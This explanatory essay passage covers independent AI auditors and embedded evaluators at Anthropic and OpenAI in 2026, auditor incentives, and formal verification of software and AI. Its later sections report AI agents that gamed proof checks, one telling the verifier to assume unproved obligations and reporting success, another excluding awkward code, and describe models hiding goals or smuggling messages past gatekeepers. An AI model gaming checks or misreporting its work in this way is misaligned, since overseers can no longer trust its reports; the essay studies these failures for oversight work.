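Legislators have also tried to shape the market for auditors. The version of California's SB 813 that senators debated in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 takes up a similar idea of independent verification organisations. This approach could bring in expertise that governments lack and give companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily. But several certifiers might compete for the same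 few clients, which would give them an incentive to lower their standards.

California's AB 1405, as the legislature considered it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before performing audits mandated by state law. It would also have given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. A public register makes it easier to trace a bad auditor, but enrolment alone does not show that an auditor does good work.

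### Amodei's plan to verify a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside the company, check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the proposal at once.

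Competing AI companies have a good reason to want independent audits. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses customers and does little to make the world safer. It also cannot inspect its rivals' data centres, and they would not hand over their research plans. An independent evaluator inside each company could tell its rivals whether it was keeping its promises without revealing how its models work.

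Suppose two companies each promise to use no more than half their chips for training until March. An auditor would need records of how each company assigns all of its chips, enough skill to distinguish training runs from ordinary service to customers, and permission to share the findings with the other company. The promise would also have to be this specific, because no auditor could verify a promise to "develop AI at a responsible pace".

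Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, saying that METR lacks the staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

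The comparison with banks is a weak part of the proposal. A bank cannot dismiss a government examiner it dislikes, because the examiner's power comes from the law, whereas an embedded evaluator's access comes from a contract with the company. The evaluator's only serious threat is to resign and explain why in public, which gives them some leverage, especially over a company that has promised access.

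The AI auditor Maurice Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards have raised objections about capture and redaction. Capture occurs when inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. An evaluator who spends months in a company's office and needs its goodwill to stay there may find it awkward to write a hostile report. Redaction, the removal of confidential passages before publication, may prevent even an evaluator who has not been captured from showing the public why the company's claims are wrong.

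### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving METR this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators are based at the company, which cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes reports that the team uses company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

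The team's first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, and the difference shows why access matters. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor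 of 1.97.

The public statement was literally consistent with both 1.97 and 1.3, so readers could not tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outside testing could not have uncovered the problem, because it concerned the company's estimate of its own research.

The same work also shows how redaction limits an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, particularly from a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's conclusions.

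Cotra's test for a good public report is that outsiders may have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's report does not meet this test, though METR is not at fault. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusions relied heavily on its own judgement. It did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are.

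### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar employee-like access on 12 September. OpenAI then published its own terms for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas for testing and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors' findings are published. Security researchers often accept such a delay because an unrepaired flaw is dangerous once it is public, but the delay also gives a company time to prepare its defence.

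On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four have rather different jobs:

- **Apollo Research** is looking into whether models could covertly work against their developers. Its staff will test four claims, including that training did not encourage such subversion and that it has not occurred during internal use.
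- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also plan an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, to find out how much those tests catch.
- **Goodfire** will study the models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and repair its training runs.

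*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is hard to call it an audit when its main purpose is to help the company debug its training.

The terms for Apollo and Transluce can be compared with those for METR at Anthropic.

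| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, six weeks |
| Access | Described as employee-like, with internal tools | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected internal tests and safety documents |
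| What the company can hold back | It can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | It can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can request redaction of non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions, and questions they could not assess | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

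Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found such a problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

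Assessors' limited access to staff is another weak point. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This is likely to deter employees who have something awkward to report. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

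OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the company invited outside assessors voluntarily. He thinks the scheme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's promise.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about the audit's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could stop Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

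Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, and the dispute is an early sign that this right matters. Without it, the public might have learned in the spring only that Apollo had spent four months at OpenAI and found no subversion.

Auditors could not yet use any of these agreements to verify a slowdown of the kind Amodei proposed. METR works with both companies and could in principle reassure each that the other is slowing down. But METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, and a company could keep a promise on that run while breaking it on another.

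### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant hired its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system in which plants did not choose their auditors, and auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

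Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

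The result is striking because the auditors came from the same profession and used the same instruments. But the experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the surprise checks. It also depended on a number that a second team could remeasure, and an evaluator's opinion about whether a model might deceive its developers is much harder to recheck. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of factories than with half a dozen AI companies and perhaps as many qualified auditors.

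An auditor's famous name is not much protection either. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that was hiding large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost both sources of income by disputing the accounts. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents. The scandal put the firm out of business, and Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

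AI evaluators have avoided the most direct conflict of interest, which is taking fees from the companies they evaluate. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, because an organisation that studies frontier models can do little without access to them.

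An AI company can also influence an evaluator with the prospect of an acquisition or a job. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Individual evaluators may hope for a job at the company they are assessing, which could pay far more than a nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods during which people who leave an auditor cannot join a company it audited, and people who leave an audited company cannot join its auditor.

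METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might already have crossed its own warning line. But both times it agreed that the risk was low. Its independence will be tested most when it thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

A sensible next step, based on the Gujarat reforms, would be for a public body or an industry fund to collect fees from all the large developers, assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat part of their work. This requires no new technology, but companies could no longer choose their auditors.

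### Few auditors and fast-changing models

Six full-time auditors would have fewer than 1,500 working days a year between them to follow thousands of training runs and internal projects. They also need unusual skills, because a good auditor of a frontier model has to understand both how tests can give misleading results and how companies can mislead auditors. Most people with that training can find work at the AI companies.

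Automation can help auditors handle the volume of work. Software could continuously monitor a model and its filters for changes, and AI could summarise records that a company refuses to show to people. But an auditor who relies on an AI summary has to trust the model that wrote it, which is a problem if the audit is meant to determine whether that kind of model can be trusted. Expanding the profession quickly is also risky, because inexperienced auditors tend to rely on checklists.

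An annual audit is also slow by the standards of the industry. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and two newer versions by December. METR's opinion on the models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. It was still useful for checking the company's reasoning, but anyone deciding in November whether to rely on Anthropic's latest model needed a more recent assessment.

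Brundage and colleagues propose auditing different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors could examine its governance and safety culture in depth at long intervals, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would cover the settings that change every day. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

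The danger is that most findings would then lapse within weeks. Companies would have reason to complain about the cost, and readers would have to check whether a certificate was still in force. That is still better than an annual certificate that looks valid long after the system it describes has been replaced.

### When the auditor gets it wrong

An auditor who can be sued for a careless report has a reason to be careful, but auditors, like developers, can be judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay the damages they owe. Suppose skipping some work would save an auditor $500,000 but create a 0.5% chance of missing a fault that causes $1 billion of harm. If the auditor has only $20 million to lose, its expected loss is $100,000, so it would save money by skipping the work.

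Unlimited liability could also drive away careful auditors. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff might reasonably refuse to give any opinion on a system if the liability could bankrupt it. The auditors who remained would probably fill their reports with so many disclaimers that nobody could rely on them.

An auditor who is never liable for a bad audit can sell favourable opinions at no risk. People hurt by an AI system often have no contract with its auditor, and courts in many countries are reluctant to let third parties sue over a careless professional opinion. The company may also cite a clean audit in its defence, so a bad audit can leave victims worse off than no audit.

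Brundage and colleagues suggest a conditional safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect auditors and safety researchers only if they act in good faith and follow established best practice. It would also address the fear that testing a model's defences could be treated as hacking or as a breach of a company's terms of use. However, best practice for auditing frontier models is only now taking shape, so a court would have little to judge an auditor against.

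Compulsory insurance for auditors could provide more money to pay claims when an audit is wrong, but insurers would have the same trouble pricing it as they have with cover for developers. Losing accreditation may be the more practical threat for now, because a bad auditor would lose all its future audit work without anyone having to prove in court that the fault it missed caused a disaster.

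## Formal verification: proving that a system meets a specification

Testers and auditors examine a sample of what a system does and infer the rest. A formal proof covers every case, including inputs nobody has thought of, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system, and that description can be wrong or incomplete. Engineers have proved useful properties of operating systems, flight-control software and small neural networks, but nobody has yet proved that a frontier model behaves safely.

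### What goes into a proof and what comes out

A proof that a program sorts lists of numbers needs a model of the program, which is a precise account of what each instruction does. It also needs a specification, which must require the output to be in increasing order and to contain the same numbers as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification. Finally, the proof needs assumptions, for example that the processor carries out its instructions correctly.

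Verification software breaks the task into many small statements called proof obligations. If a line of code reads entry *i* of a table with 100 entries, one obligation is that *i* lies between 1 and 100 whenever the program reaches that line. Automatic solvers settle most obligations. People, or lately AI models, write proofs of the harder ones, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

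The verifier may return a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that makes the system violate the specification. It may also return neither, because it ran out of time or because no verifier can settle every question about every program. A system may therefore meet its specification even if the verifier fails to prove it.

A successful proof shows that the program meets the specification on every input, provided the model and the assumptions are right. This rules out even very rare violations that tests could miss. The program can still fail if the model, the specification or an assumption is wrong, but these are usually much shorter than the program and its proof, so people have a better chance of checking them properly.

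### What the proofs about seL4 cover

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. The verified code now runs to about 10,000 lines. According to seL4's developers, later proofs show that on some processors the machine code matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler that translated it. Security proofs show that one program cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without authorisation.

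The security proofs depend on how people set the system up. If an administrator gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly allow them to interfere with each other.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted, including:

- about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
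- the hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it;
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly;
- secrets leak only through channels in the hardware model.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the confidentiality proof does not cover timing.

The developers of seL4 report that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code, but they have found small defects in every class of its unverified code. An outside test of CompCert, a compiler that also has a correctness proof, supports their claim. Researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong machine code. By early 2011, the version then under development was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find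 no such error.

Verified software has also resisted deliberate attack. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, describes verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break. An American military research programme built it for several vehicles, including a piloted helicopter.

### A neural network small enough to verify by hand

A neural network has no readable design to compare with a specification, but its arithmetic is simple enough to reason about. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(*z*) is therefore the larger of *z* and 0. Here is a network with two such units:

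*y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1*

Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to bound each part separately. Since *x* + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(*x* + 1), while ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. So *y* must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This does not prove that the specification holds, because the upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5.

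The bound is too loose because it combines the first unit's value at *x* = 1 with the second unit's value at *x* = 0 or below. The input cannot be in both places at once. Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 removes the difficulty:

- If *x* is between −1 and 0, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x* + 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If *x* is between 0 and 1, both units pass their inputs through, so *y* = (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1.

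In both cases *y* lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property for every one of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

Only the second unit required a split, because the first never receives a negative number and its behaviour is already decided. Each undecided unit can be on or off, so *k* of them have 2ᵏ possible combinations. Ten give 1,024 cases to check, while 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

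Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by tracking how the units relate to each other. In the example, ReLU(*x*) is never less than *x*, so *y* is at most (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1, which proves the property without a split. A verifier can try bounds like this first and split a unit only where they are too loose.

### From aircraft networks to frontier models

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, in a paper on a verifier called Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. Confirming a violation is easy, because one can run the network on the input that causes it. But no known method can always avoid the explosion of cases and quickly find a violation or rule one out.

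Katz and colleagues also verified networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. One property was that a network would advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. Individual checks took from minutes to more than a day. The properties suited formal proof because each network had only five inputs, such as distance and speed, and engineers could write down what good advice looked like.

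Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Recent rounds of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the typical property for an image classifier only requires the network to give a particular photograph the same label after any sufficiently small change to its pixels. Proving this for one photograph of a dog does not show that the network recognises dogs.

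The size of the allowed change to the input matters as much as the size of the network. If each pixel's value can change only slightly, the verifier can determine whether most units are on or off, which leaves few cases to check separately. A claim about everything a user might type would leave a vast number of units that could be either on or off.

Some open-weight language models have about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a model with a few billion is far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. A rounding error can then break a property that was proved for exact numbers.

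The main obstacle is that nobody has a formula for "harmful answer", and a faster verifier would not supply one. It would be possible to prove that a language model's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but that proof would not rule out the model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply proofs to AI without waiting for verifiers that can handle a whole frontier model. In their guaranteed safe AI proposal, a system would come with a world model, a specification and a verifier that together quantify its safety. They compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

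They grade possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Weak version | Intermediate version | Most ambitious versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody understands | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
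| Specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | A complete formal account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strength in one component does not make up for weakness in another.

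Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will be uncertain and suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a plan is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

With ε at 0.1%, this gives 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. Operators can respond by authorising the AI for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. This helps if they use each pause to compare the model with what actually happened, and correct the model or shut the system down. Verifying it again does not help by itself, because the risks of successive periods add up.

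### Checking the answer instead of the network

The best argument for the proposal is that nobody has to understand the AI that does the work. The AI can be any size and completely opaque, as long as it delivers each answer with a proof that the answer meets the specification. A simple program, often called a gatekeeper, checks the proof and releases the answer only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one.

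Formal verification avoids the problem that a model with bad aims can still do well on tests. Even a model that hides its goals during testing cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, so its motives matter much less.

One of their examples is translating old software from C into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave the same way as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. If the AI adds a back door that changes what the program does, no valid proof of equivalence exists and the gatekeeper rejects the translation.

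The same approach could work for plans. An AI might propose settings for an electricity grid for the next 15 minutes, and the gatekeeper would check that no line overloads in any situation the world model allows. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on the subject, describes a design with a simpler backup controller. The AI only has to keep the grid in a condition from which the backup can recover, which is easier to prove than safety over the whole time the AI is in use.

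An untrustworthy AI could still pass on a hidden message by choosing among several valid answers. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. This works well for some mathematical problems, but most useful tasks have many acceptable answers. Ammann suggests limiting the AI's choice in those cases instead of removing it.

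### The dispute over world models

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world, and would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point about the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land. In one analysis he cites, computer and software failures make up about 20% of the risk on Mars missions. If half of all missions fail, as they have historically, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

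Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. A grid model doesn't have to predict tomorrow's exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will be below 50 degrees, because a proof that holds for every temperature below 50 also holds for the real one. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that could really happen, plus some things that could not.

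The reply is correct, but such caution can make a system less useful. Suppose a self-driving car must be provably unable to hit a pedestrian, and its world model allows anyone on the pavement to step out at 2 metres per second. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and people stand one metre from its path, it can stop in time only at speeds below 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres per hour. A model in which pedestrians usually stay on the pavement would permit normal driving but would not give a guarantee. Engineers can avoid this trade-off when they control the surroundings, as in a warehouse without people.

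The argument about DNA synthesisers shows how much depends on the specification. Dickson objects that to reject every dangerous sequence, a machine would have to predict the effect of a new virus. That would mean simulating the whole human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

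Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answers that nobody needs to predict harm automatically. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and engineers could prove that the machine makes nothing else. This largely meets the objection, because comparing a sequence with a list is ordinary computing. But the proof then ensures safety only if the board is right about the biology, and a researcher with a new sequence has to wait for approval.

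Ammann proposes a different rule that would block any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. She concedes that the rule would also block some useful gene therapies and that no one can yet check it.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no altered circuits or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could link a proof to a particular device. People would then have to trust that hardware as well.

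### How much work can a proof cover?

Even a perfect gatekeeper is useful only for tasks with a formal specification. A company that wants a persuasive advertisement, or a patient who wants advice about a difficult choice, cannot write down a formula that every good answer satisfies. So Omohundro seems to go much too far when he argues that an AI that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved.

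Ammann makes a narrower claim. She agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots but recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Many such applications might together cover a good deal of valuable work.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would be enough, because developers who restrict themselves to verifiable software would lose to those who use machine learning for everything else. A user can also easily turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying that action out.

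Omohundro replies that powerful AI will find any weakness left in the systems around it, so the world needs formally verified infrastructure regardless of what the AI companies do. This is a good reason to verify power stations and communications software, but doing so would not make a general-purpose assistant safe. On that narrower question, the critics have the stronger argument.

### Why ARIA changed its programme

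The largest public test of these ideas has also moved towards infrastructure. *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the 2024 proposal's lead author, set it up. The original plan was to use frontier AI for economically important work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through gatekeepers.

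In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to developing the tools. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, and Dalrymple became an adviser while Ammann took over as director.

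In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann admits that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Developers had already released the kind of powerful AI that the plan was supposed to keep behind gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

By early December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. In the call for applicants, Ammann promised eight-week cycles of work, each ending with an independent team attacking the results. This is a sensible precaution, because attackers can look for weaknesses that the specifications don't cover.

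This is a large retreat from the original aim. If the projects succeed, they will show that AI can help produce secure software, but they will leave open whether a gatekeeper can make frontier AI safe in physical systems.

### AI now writes the proofs

For decades, formal verification was limited to a few critical programs because writing proofs took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort for seL4 at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, while Ammann gives 27 person-years.

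AI has greatly reduced the work required. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two computer scientists at MIT, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), they report that the project took 102 days, starting with only an idea. They typed about 6,000 prompts, with a median length of 13 words, and the agents wrote most of the resulting 1.6 million lines.

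| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | About 10,000 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Human effort | 20 to 27 person-years | Two people over 102 days |
| Size of the proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Assembly and start-up code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Leaks of secrets between programs | Ruled out for the channels in the model | Not covered |

The two projects proved different things, so the figures only roughly measure the saving. The seL4 team also had to invent many of its methods, which later projects have learned from. Even so, the gap is very large, and xv6's developers had not designed it for verification. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, and one in the official model of the processor.

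Agents also wrote a verified garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, for the programming language OCaml. It has more than 100,000 lines of code and proofs, according to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*. In a talk by Lean (2026), the project behind a popular proof checker, a developer of Microsoft's cryptographic software describes "verifying code faster than we can write it". Results still vary between proof languages. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82% of specifications in one language but only 27% in another.

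In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes supervising AI agents that wrote and verified cryptographic and communications software at the German security company secunet. One encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates, from that comparison alone, that the cost fell by a factor of 20 to 40. For most of the software, the agents proved only that it would not crash or misuse memory, not that it computed the right results.

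A proof checker suits AI-written work because it rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. Nobody needs to read the 1.6 million lines about xv6, so people can concentrate on what the main theorem means. Its statement depends on about 4,600 lines of the researchers' own definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines.

### Choosing what to prove

A wrong specification becomes more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce, because an agent will prove the wrong thing as readily as the right one. In Philipp's project, an agent put two ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. Every proof obligation passed, because the specification didn't include the order of the ingredients. Even the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work, and the error appeared only when independent software tried to read the first encrypted message.

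Agents also sometimes weaken the specification or the proof so that verification passes. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, so it instructed the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, but the agents then excluded awkward code from verification in many places. A blanket ban on exclusions was impractical because some code legitimately has to be left out.

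A theorem about xv6 had a less visible flaw. It was supposed to show that files remain consistent after a power failure, but it was true only because it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, which made it worthless. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished, and had to redesign the proof.

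Their main theorem also shows why a correct result needs careful reading. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem guarantees that the system can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran theirs to confirm that it responded.

Dickson predicted that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling and specification, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents effective at completing proofs but poor at inventing the abstractions that make a large proof manageable. Several times an agent made no progress for days until the researchers stated the goal more precisely. AI did help them refine specifications, because failed proof attempts often revealed cases they had overlooked.

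Ammann expects that as proofs grow, human trust will become concentrated in specifications and assumptions, and her programme is funding tools to help people examine them. People can often check a specification for ordinary software against an independent reference, such as a published standard or another company's program, but no such reference exists for a requirement like "does not help a terrorist".

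For frontier AI, the most useful proofs in the near future will probably be about the software around a model. The theorem about xv6 already covers a sandbox in which an unverified program can change only the files it received access to at the start. A similar proof for the software that confines an AI agent would remove many of the flaws the agent might exploit, though somebody would still have to configure the sandbox correctly. If the agent's job includes sending email, the specification has to allow that, and the proof will not cover what the agent writes.

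## Theorems about what no verifier can decide

A verifier sometimes returns neither a proof nor a counterexample, and faster computers will never fully eliminate such cases. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer certain yes-or-no questions about programs, and "is this program safe?" is usually one of them. Several recent papers conclude that nobody can prove advanced AI safe, but their conclusions depend on extra premises that are much easier to dispute than Turing's theorem.

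### Halting and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out from a program's code and input whether it will eventually stop, or "halt", rather than run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year might still stop later.

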